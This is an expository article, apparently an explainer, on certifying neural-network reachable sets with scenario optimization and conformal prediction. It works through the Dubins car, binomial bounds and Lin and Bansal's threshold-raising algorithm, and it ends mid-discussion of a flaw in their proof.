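# Scenario optimization and conformal prediction for certifying learned reachable sets

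## Learned reachable sets and why they need certifying

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that works out which states a moving system can get into, or cannot keep out of, given its dynamics and the limits on its controls. Engineers use it to check that aircraft keep their separation or that a drone can always dodge an obstacle. For systems with many state variables, the exact calculation takes too much computation, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the answer. Because the approximation contains errors, some of them dangerous, researchers then simulate the system from many random starting states, count the failures, and use the count to calculate a certificate, which is a statistical bound on how often the system fails. The mathematics for this bound comes from scenario optimization and conformal prediction. Scenario optimization solves an optimization problem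 against randomly sampled constraints and bounds how often a new constraint would rule the solution out. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranked scores of held-out data, so that a new score falls below it with a stated probability.

### A car and a disc

The standard small example is a car known as Dubins3D, in the version that Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use to develop their method. Its state $x$ has three parts, the position $(p_x, p_y)$ and the heading $\theta$. The car moves at a constant speed $v$ of 0.6 metres per second, and the only control is the steering rate $u$, anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1 radians per second:

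$$\dot p_x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = u.$$

The car must stay out of a disc of radius 0.25 metres centred on the origin. It cannot brake, and its tightest turn has a radius of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55 metres, which is more than twice the radius of the disc. The car can therefore be well outside the disc and already unable to avoid entering it.

The states inside the disc form the failure set. A margin function $l$ measures the distance to its edge,

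$$l(x) = \sqrt{p_x^2 + p_y^2} - 0.25,$$

positive outside the disc and zero or negative on and within it. For a trajectory that starts at $x$ under some steering signal $u(\cdot)$ and runs until a final time $T$, what matters is the smallest margin along the way. Write $\xi_x^u(\tau)$ for the state at time $\tau$; then

$$J_u(x) = \min_{\tau\in[0,T]} l\big(\xi_x^u(\tau)\big), \qquad V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} J_u(x).$$

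The value function $V$ is the best value of that smallest margin that any steering can achieve. If $V(x)$ is positive, some steering keeps the car out of the disc until $T$. The states where $V(x)$ is zero or less, from which no steering does, make up the backward reachable tube. It is called a tube because entering the failure set at any time within the horizon counts. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that lead into the failure set at exactly the final time.

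Take a car pointing straight at the centre of the disc from half a metre away, with a horizon of two seconds. Its present margin is a comfortable 0.25 metres. The best it can do is full lock, to either side, and from a distance $D$ with turning radius $r$ that brings it within $\sqrt{D^2+r^2}-r$ of the centre. For half a metre the result is 0.19 metres, so $V$ is about −0.06 and the car is in the tube. From 0.7 metres the same turn clears the disc by about 0.09 metres. The changeover comes at roughly 0.58 metres. (These figures are an illustrative calculation from the car's parameters and come from no paper.)

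The value function also supplies a way to steer. With less time left there is less time to fail, so the value depends on the time $t$ as well, and the best controller picks at each moment the input that pushes the state towards higher value:

$$u^*(x,t) = \arg\max_u \nabla V(x,t)\cdot f(x,u),$$

where $f$ is the right-hand side of the dynamics. Steering affects only the heading, so for the car the rule reduces to full lock in whichever direction $V$ rises with $\theta$. Put a network's approximation $\tilde V$ in place of $V$ and the same rule gives the induced controller. The car then turns left or right on the sign of one derivative of the network.

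### From grids to networks

The classical way to find $V$ is to solve a partial differential equation backwards from the final time, where $V(x,T)=l(x)$:

$$\min\Big\{\tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \nabla V\cdot f(x,u),\; l(x)-V(x,t)\Big\} = 0.$$

The first term carries the value back in time along the best control. The second keeps $V$ from exceeding the present margin, so a path that takes the car through the disc and out the other side still counts as unsafe. Solvers compute this on a grid. For the car, 101 points along each axis make about a million points, and Lin and Bansal used this grid to compute their ground truth. Six variables at the same resolution would need about $10^{12}$ points and nine about $10^{18}$. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions and notes that attempts at seven, on very coarse grids, quickly accumulated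 numerical errors. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives this exponential growth in computation as the reason classical methods are limited to low-dimensional systems.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training needs no solved examples. It draws random states and times and penalizes the network for the amount by which its derivatives fail to satisfy the equation, plus any mismatch with $l$ at the final time. The second penalty is essential because a network that output −0.25 everywhere would satisfy the car's equation perfectly. Bansal and Tomlin chose sine functions for the network's units because both the loss and the controller depend on derivatives, which the more common piecewise-linear units represent badly. They trained a network for three cars, a nine-dimensional problem, in about 20 hours. Li, Verma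 and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, have since trained networks for problems with up to 50 dimensions.

### Unsafe states outside the learned tube

A learned tube can have two kinds of error. It may include states from which the car could have escaped, which needlessly restricts where the car can go. It may also leave out states from which no steering can prevent failure, so a driver who trusts the tube could enter them. Only this second error violates the safety guarantee. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) call the first kind of error conservative and the second optimistic.

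Both errors appear with the Dubins car. In 2022 Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped one network's training after 8,000 passes instead of the usual 100,000, and its tube came out smaller than the true one near the heading $\theta=\pi$. The heading coordinate is a more likely cause than the car itself. The angles $\pi$ and $-\pi$ are the same direction, but a plain network doesn't have to give them the same output. Nothing about the car makes $\pi$ harder, because the disc is round and so the true tube at one heading is a rotated copy of the tube at any other. The fully trained network, whose training took the periodicity of the heading into account, erred slightly on the cautious side.

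A low training loss does not rule out optimistic errors. Even a small error in the value leaves some states on the wrong side of zero. On a three-dimensional pursuit between two vehicles, Bansal and Tomlin measured a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$ against a grid solution, a typical error of 0.01, and still found 0.43% of the volume misclassified. That comparison needs a grid solution, which nobody has in nine dimensions. The training loss is weaker evidence than such a comparison because it measures the average violation of the equation over sampled points, and a large violation in a small region barely changes the average.

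Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, found that on the same pursuit problem, a network trained for 100,000 passes on an average loss was noticeably less accurate where the two vehicles face each other. Penalizing the largest residual instead of the average for another 1,000 passes, which took about five minutes, improved it. Hofgard also proves that if the largest residual goes to zero, the network converges to $V$ uniformly. The theorem concerns a limit, so it gives no error figure for a network whose loss has settled at some small positive number. It also assumes a smooth $V$, but even the Dubins car's value function has a crease along the head-on states, where turning left and turning right are equally good.

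A harsher result holds for a related problem, control with random noise in the dynamics. *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which the average residual is arbitrarily small while the error in the solution is arbitrarily large. For the usual squared loss, the construction works in eight or more dimensions. The theorem does not carry over directly to reachability, because the noise adds a term that the reachability equation lacks, but it shows that a small average residual does not, in general, guarantee a good solution.

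In simulation, some states that recent networks class as safe still lead to failure. Li and colleagues drew 2,048 random starting states for each of two high-dimensional pursuit games and simulated both sides playing by the learned value function. Of the states that the network classed as safe, 99.1% stayed safe in the ten-dimensional game and 96.4% in the fifty-dimensional game.

### What a simulated trajectory proves

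Call one simulated trajectory from a sampled starting state, under the induced controller, a rollout. Its rollout margin $J(x)$ is the smallest safety margin along it, and the rollout fails if $J(x)$ is zero or less. The induced controller is one way of steering among all those over which $V$ takes the best, so it cannot do better than the best:

$$J(x) \le V(x).$$

Every certificate of the kind described above depends on the inequality $J(x) \le V(x)$. If a rollout succeeds, then $0 < J(x) \le V(x)$, so the starting state lies outside the true tube. The rollout itself proves this, because it exhibits steering that works. The argument does not require $\tilde V$ to be accurate. As Lin and Bansal point out, the value function and the controller can come from any tool, because a bad network only produces more failed rollouts.

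A failed rollout proves much less, because the induced controller can fail from a safe state. In the earlier example, the car is 0.7 metres from the centre and pointing straight at it, and steering at full lock would save it with 0.09 metres to spare. But if the network's slope has the wrong sign around the crease, the controller steers the car back whenever it drifts off line. The car then drives through the middle of the disc, and $J$ is −0.25 although $V$ is positive.

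So the failed rollouts include every truly unsafe start and possibly some that a better controller would have saved. For starting states drawn at random from any fixed distribution,

$$\Pr\big(V(x)\le 0\big) \;\le\; \Pr\big(J(x)\le 0\big),$$

and an upper bound on the right-hand side is automatically one on the left. The overcount errs towards caution. Its cost is that a clumsy controller can make a perfectly good region look bad. Anyone who means to run the induced controller will care more about the right-hand side anyway, since those are the crashes that would actually happen.

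The inequality holds only if the simulator's dynamics are correct and its time steps are short enough to catch the car briefly clipping the disc's edge. "Safe" means safe until $T$, so a car that is safe at the end of the horizon may be about to hit something. The inequality also requires that there be no adversary. If the tube allows for a worst-case disturbance, as in the definition that *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) treats as standard, surviving one simulated gust does not prove that the car would survive the worst one.

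When the target set is a goal to reach rather than a hazard to avoid, the signs flip. The controller minimizes $J$, and a rollout succeeds when $J \le 0$.

### The threshold and the two numbers in a certificate

With a perfect network, the safe states would be exactly those with a value above zero. With an imperfect one it makes sense to ask for more. Choose a threshold $\delta$ and declare safe only the states whose learned value exceeds it:

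$$S = \{x : \tilde V(x,0) > \delta\}.$$

This is the candidate safe set. Raising $\delta$ shrinks it and, if the network's errors are mostly near the boundary, removes failures faster than it removes good states. Li and colleagues report figures for a six-dimensional quadrotor that must reach a goal without crashing, so the signs are flipped. Their network predicted success from 922 sampled starts, but 85 of the rollouts crashed or ran out of time. Of these failures, 51 had learned values within 0.05 of zero. Moving the threshold by 0.05 would remove 97 starts, including those 51, and cut the failure rate from 9.2% to 4.1%. The other 34 failures lie deeper in the set, so a small shift would not remove them. The first certification algorithm, from 2022, keeps moving the threshold until no sampled rollout fails.

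For a given threshold, the violation rate is the probability that a state drawn from $S$ gives a failed rollout. The distribution used to draw states is called the certification distribution and is usually uniform over $S$. In practice, one samples states uniformly from the whole state space and discards those whose learned value is too low. A finite number of rollouts cannot determine the violation rate exactly, but it can support the claim that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the violation rate is at most $\varepsilon$.

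Under uniform sampling, $\varepsilon$ caps the share of $S$, by volume, from which the induced controller fails. $\beta$ caps the probability that this bound is false because the sampled states happened to miss the bad regions, an error that nothing in the sample would reveal. If a hundred teams each certified a set on fresh samples with $\beta = 0.01$, on average at most one of them would get a false bound. Lin and Bansal set $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$ in their 2022 experiments. This $\beta$ makes the risk of an unlucky sample negligible, but it is not the car's chance of a crash, which the certificate allows to be as high as one in a thousand for a start drawn uniformly from $S$.

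## Scenario optimization, conformal prediction and the binomial test before 2022

The problem of obtaining ε and β from a finite sample is much older than learned reachable sets. An engineer who fixes the candidate safe set before sampling need only count the failures and apply a binomial test. Usually, though, the engineer wants to use the same rollouts to help choose the threshold, and the binomial test does not allow for that. Scenario optimization, from control theory, and conformal prediction, from machine learning, both handle a set that the data helped to choose. For a single threshold, they lead to the same formula, which contains the same sum as the binomial test.

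### Counting failures on a fixed set

Fix the set $S$ and the controller, draw $N$ starting states independently from the certification distribution, and run a rollout from each. Every rollout fails with the same unknown probability $p$, the violation rate, so the number of failures $K$ has a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer is

$$B_N(k,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

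This chance shrinks as $p$ grows. To see why, imagine that each rollout comes with a random number between 0 and 1 and fails when the number is below $p$. Raising $p$ can turn successes into failures but never the reverse. A high violation rate therefore makes a low count unlikely, and the upper limit ε is the rate at which the chance has dropped to exactly β:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}=\beta.$$

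The solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. If all $N$ rollouts fail, the equation has no solution and ε is 1.

To prove that the bound works, let $\varepsilon(K)$ be the limit computed from the observed count $K$. The bound is false when $\varepsilon(K)<p$. Because $B_N$ falls as the rate rises, this happens exactly when $B_N(K,p)<\beta$. Let $k^*$ be the largest count with $B_N(k^*,p)<\beta$. Then the bound is false only if $K\le k^*$, which has probability $B_N(k^*,p)<\beta$. If there is no such count, the bound is never false. The argument holds for every $p$, so it needs no prior guess at the violation rate.

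As an illustration, suppose 2 of 100 rollouts fail, an observed rate of 2%, and β is 0.05. A true failure rate of 5% would still give two failures or fewer 11.8% of the time, so it can't be ruled out. At a true rate of 7%, the chance is only 2.6%. The chance equals 5% at a true rate of 6.16%, which is the bound. With one failure the bound would have been 4.66%, and with none 2.95%. With no failures the equation reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N=\beta$, so ε is roughly $\ln(1/\beta)/N$. Because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, going from 0.05 to the $10^{-16}$ that Lin and Bansal used takes only about twelve times as many failure-free rollouts for the same ε.

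Because $K$ is a whole number, the true risk of a false bound is usually below β. If the violation rate in the example is 5%, the bound is false only when at most one rollout fails, which has a probability of 3.7%. If the rate is 2%, the bound can't be false, since even a sample with no failures gives a bound of 2.95%.

Engineers and computer scientists both use binomial proportion confidence intervals. Coppola and Mazo (2025) point out in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that many tasks in control, including certifying a system's statistical safety, reduce to estimating a proportion from independent trials. In machine learning, the same calculation bounds a classifier's error rate from its mistakes on held-out examples. Vovk (2012) reports in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that several researchers have found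 this held-out estimate surprisingly hard to improve on.

The proof requires $S$ to be fixed before the engineer sees the rollouts. Suppose the engineer sees the two failures and raises the threshold until both of their starting states drop out of $S$. The remaining rollouts contain no failures, but only because the engineer chose $S$ to exclude them. The failure count then no longer has a binomial distribution, so the proof doesn't apply.

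### Optimizing against sampled constraints

Scenario optimization deals with decisions that depend on a sample. For example, a drone drops parcels onto a field, and the wind scatters them. Its operator wants to fence off the smallest circle that will contain nearly all the landing points. She doesn't know their distribution, but she can make $N$ test drops and draw the smallest circle that contains the results. She then needs to know the probability that the next parcel will land outside it.

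In general there is a decision $z$ with $d$ components, a random scenario $\omega$, and a constraint $g(z,\omega)\le 0$ that the decision should satisfy for almost every scenario. The scenario program imposes the constraint only for the sampled scenarios:

$$\min_z\; c^\top z \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(z,\omega_i)\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N.$$

For the circle, $z$ consists of the two coordinates of the centre and the radius, so $d=3$. The cost is the radius, and $g$ is the distance from the centre to the landing point minus the radius. The classical theory requires $g$ to be convex in $z$ and the solution to be unique. It puts almost no restriction on how $g$ depends on $\omega$ and assumes nothing about the distribution of $\omega$, so a scenario could be the outcome of a complicated simulation.

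Let $z^*$ be the solution. Its violation probability is the chance that a fresh scenario breaks the constraint,

$$W=\Pr\{g(z^*,\omega)>0\}.$$

$W$ is random because different test drops would have produced a different circle. Calafiore and Campi (2005) proved in *Uncertain convex programs* that with enough samples the solution violates only a small portion of the original constraints, and gave an explicit bound on that portion.

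The theory depends on a limit on the number of support constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal changes the solution. For the circle, these are the two or three landing points on the edge that determine it. A convex problem in $d$ variables has at most $d$ support constraints, a result restated in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024).

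This limit already gives the average of $W$. Add the next parcel to the $N$ test drops and draw the smallest circle around all $N+1$ points. If the new parcel lies outside the old circle, then removing it changes the new circle, so it is a support point. At most $d$ of the $N+1$ points are support points, and since all the points come from the same distribution, the newest is no likelier than any other to be among them. Hence

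$$\mathbb{E}[W]\le\frac{d}{N+1}.$$

With 99 test drops, the next parcel lands outside at most 3% of the time on average. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, count this inequality among the first results of scenario theory.

An average doesn't tell the operator much about the one circle she has drawn. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, established how $W$ varies from sample to sample. For every convex scenario program,

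$$\Pr\{W>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}=B_N(d-1,\varepsilon).$$

The two sides are equal for fully supported problems, which have exactly $d$ support constraints with probability one, so no smaller bound can hold for every convex problem. $W$ has the same distribution in all fully supported problems. The parcel circle is not fully supported, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter sometimes determine it without a third, so the formula is conservative for the circle.

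To guarantee $W\le\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\beta$, the operator needs an $N$ large enough to bring $B_N(d-1,\varepsilon)$ down to β. A computer finds it at once, but there is also a sufficient condition that fits on one line:

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\Big).$$

It follows from Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how far a binomial count falls below its mean. For $m\le N\varepsilon$,

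$$B_N(m,\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{(N\varepsilon-m)^2}{2N\varepsilon}\Big)\le\exp\Big(m-\frac{N\varepsilon}{2}\Big),$$

where the second step expands the square and drops a term that only helps. Setting $m=d-1$ and asking for the right-hand side to be at most β gives the condition with $d-1$ in place of $d$; the usual version is slightly looser. The convenience is expensive. For the parcel circle with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the one-line condition asks for 305 drops, while solving the sum directly gives 165 (an illustrative calculation).

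Before 2022, control engineers were already using scenario programs on another kind of reachable set, the forward reachable set, which contains the states that a system can get to from given starting states. They simulated many trajectories and found the smallest set of a chosen shape that contained all the end points. Dietrich and colleagues cite work of this kind from 2017 to 2020.

Their own method solves the problem, counts the support constraints, and calculates ε from the count, using a 2018 theorem that does not need convexity. Counting can give a smaller ε even in a convex problem. In one example, they divided the plane into 400 cells, simulated 1,000 trajectories of a chaotic oscillator, and kept the cells where at least one trajectory ended. Only 67 of the trajectories were support scenarios, which gave an ε of 0.25 at β = $10^{-9}$. The 2008 formula, with $d=400$, would give about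 0.49 (an illustrative calculation).

### Leaving out the worst scenarios

One freak gust can double the size of the fence. The operator may prefer to ignore the $r$ most inconvenient drops and draw a smaller circle around the rest, accepting that more parcels will land outside. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out what this costs in certainty. If $r$ of the $N$ constraints go, by any rule of removal, then

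$$\Pr\{W>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\binom{r+d-1}{r}\,B_N(r+d-1,\varepsilon).$$

The operator chooses $r$ in advance, unlike $k$, which is the number of failures she observes. The sum now runs up to $r+d-1$ because each discarded scenario counts against the solution just as a support constraint does. The binomial coefficient in front is needed because the operator can see all the points before choosing which to drop. Several different choices can each leave exactly $r$ points outside a circle, and the bound has to cover all of them. For three variables and five discards, the coefficient is 21. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite later work that removes this coefficient, provided that the operator always discards a whole set of support constraints at a time.

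With one decision variable the coefficient is 1. Suppose the fence must be centred on the drone's target, so that only its radius $q$ is free, and let $R_i$ be the distance from the target to the $i$-th parcel. The problem becomes

$$\min_q\; q\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i\le q\ \text{ for all but } r \text{ of the } N \text{ drops},$$

and the solution is the $(r+1)$-th largest distance. The bound simplifies to

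$$\Pr\{W>\varepsilon\}\le B_N(r,\varepsilon).$$

This is the sum from the binomial test, with the number of discards in place of the number of failures. Here only one choice of $r$ points to discard gives the smallest possible radius, so the bound doesn't have to account for other choices.

### Ranking held-out scores

Conformal prediction yields the same threshold from a different starting point. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders published it in 1999 as a way to attach a reliable margin of error to the output of any prediction algorithm. The original version uses all the data both to train the predictor and to calibrate it, which takes a lot of computation. A 2002 version needs less computation because it splits the data, using one part for training and the other for calibration. Vovk calls this version "inductive" conformal prediction, while most recent authors call it "split".

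Suppose a model predicts where a parcel will land from the wind at the moment of release. The operator trains the model on some of the test drops and keeps $N$ others aside as a calibration sample. For each of these she computes a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the distance $R_i$ between the predicted and the actual landing point. She picks an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes as her threshold the one in position

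$$m=\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the next parcel she predicts "within this distance of the point the model gives". If $m$ comes out larger than $N$, the sample is too small for the chosen $\alpha$ and the threshold is infinite.

With 99 scores and $\alpha=0.05$, $m$ is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-largest score. The next parcel's score exceeds it with probability at most 5%, however bad the model is. A bad model has larger errors, which raise the threshold and make its predictions less precise.

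The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the $N$ old scores and the new one stays the same if one shuffles their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite batch. Assume first that no two scores are equal. Rank all $N+1$ scores together. By exchangeability the new score is equally likely to take each of the $N+1$ ranks. It exceeds the $m$-th smallest of the old scores exactly when its own rank is $m+1$ or higher, and that leaves $N+1-m$ ranks out of $N+1$. So

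$$\Pr\{R_{\text{new}}>R_{(m)}\}=\frac{N+1-m}{N+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $R_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th smallest old score. Ties can only lower the probability, because a new score equal to the threshold does not exceed it.

The calibration sample must not include training data. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the training examples' scores would be too small and not interchangeable with a new example's score.

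### Coverage on average and coverage for most samples

The probability in that proof covers both the calibration sample and the new score. If many operators each calibrate on their own 99 drops and then drop one new parcel, about 5% of the new parcels will exceed their operator's threshold. But a real operator calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of parcels. If her calibration drops happened to fall on calm days, the threshold is too small, and more than 5% of her parcels will exceed it for as long as she uses it.

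Let $W$ be the probability that a fresh score exceeds the threshold, with the calibration sample held fixed. Split conformal prediction guarantees that $\mathbb{E}[W]\le\alpha$, which bounds only the average of $W$ over calibration samples. An operator needs $W\le\varepsilon$ to hold with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the calibration sample, as in a certificate for a reachable set. Vovk showed that split conformal prediction also provides this guarantee, without any change to the method.

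The derivation requires independent scores, which is stronger than exchangeability. Let the threshold be the $(r+1)$-th largest of $N$ scores from a continuous distribution, so that exactly $r$ of them lie above it. Choose an ε and let $q_\varepsilon$ be the level that a fresh score exceeds with probability exactly ε. Then $W$ is greater than ε precisely when the threshold lies below $q_\varepsilon$. The threshold lies below $q_\varepsilon$ precisely when at most $r$ of the $N$ scores are above $q_\varepsilon$. Since $q_\varepsilon$ is a fixed number that does not depend on the sample, each score is above it with probability ε, independently of the others, and their number is binomial. Therefore

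$$\Pr\{W>\varepsilon\}=\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}=B_N(r,\varepsilon).$$

This is the one-variable discarding bound, but with equality. If the scores can tie, the equality becomes "at most", and the guarantee still holds. O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) and Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, later proved more general links between the two theories.

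Differentiating the sum with respect to ε makes neighbouring terms cancel, and what is left is the probability density of $W$:

$$f(\varepsilon)=(N-r)\binom{N}{r}\varepsilon^{r}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-r-1}.$$

This is the density of the Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $N-r$. Its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[W]=\frac{r+1}{N+1},$$

and its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(N+2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean.

The mean of $W$ can also be found without calculus. For each continuous score, the probability that a fresh score exceeds it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $W$ is the $(r+1)$-th smallest of these $N$ probabilities. They divide the interval into $N+1$ gaps, each with average length $1/(N+1)$. $W$ lies at the end of the first $r+1$ gaps, so its mean is $(r+1)/(N+1)$. For the threshold from the earlier proof, $r+1=N+1-m$, so this mean equals the probability found by counting ranks.

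For the operator with 99 scores and the fifth-largest as threshold, $W$ has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2%. About 44% of calibration samples give a threshold that new parcels exceed more than 5% of the time, and 2.5% of samples give one that they exceed more than 10% of the time. With β = 0.05, all she can claim is that $W$ is at most 9.0%. If she needs $W\le 5\%$ with that confidence, she must use the second-largest score instead, and then the claim holds for 96% of calibration samples. (These percentages are an illustrative calculation.)

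Vovk compared the predicted spread with real data, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits. He calibrated it on 999 images at the 5% level and tested it on 1,000 others. Under the Beta distribution, $W$ has a standard deviation of 0.69%. The limited size of the test set adds about as much noise again, so the predicted standard deviation of the measured error rate is 0.98%. The measured standard deviation was 0.95% over 100 random splits of the data, and further batches of 100 splits gave values from 0.81% to 1.04%. The data therefore agree with the theory about as closely as such an experiment can show.

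Vovk notes that the law has forerunners in the theory of tolerance regions, which are ranges constructed to contain a stated share of a population. Wilks introduced the simplest of them in 1941, and by 1947 Tukey was working with much more general ones. Classical statisticians also distinguished between the two guarantees, using one kind of tolerance region that contains the stated share on average and another that contains it with a stated confidence.

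Many papers replace the binomial sum with a simpler bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the nominal error rate:

$$W\le\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\beta.$$

The margin in Hoeffding's inequality doesn't shrink with $\alpha$, so it is a poor choice for safety work, where the rates are small. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), Duchi proved a version whose margin does shrink with $\alpha$. In an illustrative calculation with 10,000 scores and β = 0.05, the threshold is the eleventh-largest score, so one score in a thousand lies above it. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds $W$ by 1.3%, Duchi's version by 0.23%, and the exact sum by 0.17%. Since a computer solves the exact equation instantly, the approximations are mainly useful in proofs.

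### A random count or a random threshold

The same sum now has two meanings, one for a fixed ring with a random number of parcels outside it and one for the reverse. Suppose the parcel operator paints a ring on the grass before making 100 test drops, and two parcels land outside it. The Clopper-Pearson bound with $k=2$ and β = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 6.16% on the share of future parcels that will land outside. Suppose instead that she decides beforehand to leave out two parcels, makes the 100 drops, and then draws the ring through the third-farthest one. Putting $r=2$ into the order-statistic law gives the same equation and the same 6.16%.

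The two guarantees fail in different ways. The painted ring has a fixed true miss rate, and its guarantee fails if, by chance, so few drops miss that the calculated limit falls below that rate. For the drawn ring, the limit of 6.16% is known before the first drop, and the guarantee fails if the ring happens to be drawn so small that its true miss rate exceeds the limit.

Neither proof covers an operator who looks at the landing points before deciding how many to leave out. She might notice that four parcels landed far from the others and draw the ring just inside them. Both the ring and the number left out, $r$, then depend on the sample, but one proof assumes that the ring was fixed beforehand and the other assumes that $r$ was.

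A simple fix is to list in advance the values of $r$ she is willing to use and divide β among them. With ten candidates, from 0 to 9, each gets 0.005 instead of 0.05. The chance that at least one of the ten bounds is false is then at most 0.05, so she may choose any of them after seeing the data. For $r=2$, the bound rises from 6.2% to 8.9% (an illustrative calculation).

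## 2022 to 2023: raising the threshold until no sampled rollout fails

An engineer can also use failed rollouts to set the threshold without invalidating the test, as long as each new threshold is tested on new rollouts. Lin and Bansal used this idea in 2022 to certify learned reachable tubes, and presented their method at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2023. The method raises the threshold past the failures found so far, samples again above it, and stops when every rollout in a batch succeeds.

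### The ideal correction

Suppose someone could run a rollout from every state in the state space $X$. The best threshold would then be the highest learned value of any state whose rollout fails:

$$\delta^*=\max_{x\in X}\{\tilde V(x,0)\,:\,J(x)\le 0\}.$$

We call this the ideal correction. Lin and Bansal prove that every state $x$ with a learned value above $\delta^*$ is safe. If the rollout from $x$ failed, its learned value could not exceed $\delta^*$, because $\delta^*$ is the maximum learned value over all states whose rollouts fail. So the rollout succeeds and $J(x)>0$. Since $J(x)\le V(x)$, the true value $V(x)$ is also positive. If no rollout fails from any state, they set $\delta^*$ to $-\infty$ and the whole state space counts as safe.

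A bad network only raises $\delta^*$ and shrinks the safe set. In the worst case, the state with the highest learned value fails, and the safe set is empty.

The states above $\delta^*$ form the largest failure-free set that a single threshold can produce, because any lower threshold would let at least one failing state into the candidate safe set $S$. Lin and Bansal call $\delta^*$ the smallest uniform adjustment that guarantees safety, which is right if the car will use the induced controller. If the question is only whether some steering could save the car, a lower threshold might be enough, because a better controller might have kept the car safe from the failing state that determines $\delta^*$ onward.

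Nobody can compute $\delta^*$ exactly in a realistic problem. The learned value and the rollout margin can both have many local peaks, and the margin can be computed only by simulating one state at a time. An optimizer can search for the failing state with the highest learned value, but it can't guarantee that it has found it.

### Sampling, raising and resampling

Lin and Bansal approximate the ideal correction with a loop:

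1. Set the threshold to $-\infty$, so that $S$ is the whole state space.
2. Draw $N$ starting states independently and uniformly from $S$, and run a rollout from each.
3. If any rollouts fail, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and return to step 2 with the smaller $S$.
4. If none fails, stop and return the threshold.

The loop stops after at most $M$ rounds. The threshold can only rise, because every sampled state has a value above it. On their conference poster, Lin and Bansal describe the same steps as sampling outside the tube, expanding it to capture the unsafe states, and repeating.

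The returned threshold is the learned value of a state that failed, so it cannot exceed $\delta^*$. The loop approaches the ideal correction from below and usually stops before reaching it. Failing states with learned values between the returned threshold and $\delta^*$ remain in $S$, and the certificate limits how much of $S$ they occupy.

In practice, Lin and Bansal found that the loop stopped within three or four rounds. They suggest that it stops sooner for a better network, but an early stop is only weak evidence of a good network, because the loop should stop quickly for most networks. If $K$ rollouts fail in a round, raising the threshold to the highest of them leaves an average of $1/(K+1)$ of the failing states above it. Suppose a tenth of the state space fails and $N$ is 75,683, the batch size in their experiments. The first round then produces about 7,600 failures, and the failing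 states still above the new threshold occupy only about 1/75,683 of the state space. The second round should therefore find about one failure, or a few if $S$ has shrunk a lot. If later rounds shrink $S$ very little, the loop takes an average of 2.7 rounds when the first round hardly shrinks $S$ and 3.7 when it removes nearly all of $S$.

### The theorem and the gap in its proof

Lin and Bansal's theorem requires batches of size

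$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+1\Big).$$

If the loop then stops on a batch without failures, they conclude that with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim S}\big(V(x)\le 0\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The sample size is the one-line scenario condition with a single decision variable. For $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$ it gives 75,683.

To prove the theorem, Lin and Bansal first rewrite the ideal correction as an optimization problem: find the smallest number $g$ such that $\tilde V(x,0)\le g$ for every state $x$ whose rollout fails. Each failing state imposes one linear constraint. Sampling the states turns this into a scenario program with $d=1$. They then apply the scenario theorem to the loop's last round, noting that its samples came independently and uniformly from the final $S$ and that the loop didn't move the threshold afterwards. The scenario theorem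 bounds the probability that a fresh state from $S$ gives a failed rollout, and the inequality $J\le V$ turns this into a bound on the truly unsafe states.

One flaw in this proof is that the scenario program has no solution when a batch contains no failures. No sampled state then constrains $g$, so $g$ can be arbitrarily low. This is easy to fix by requiring $g$ to be at least the current threshold.

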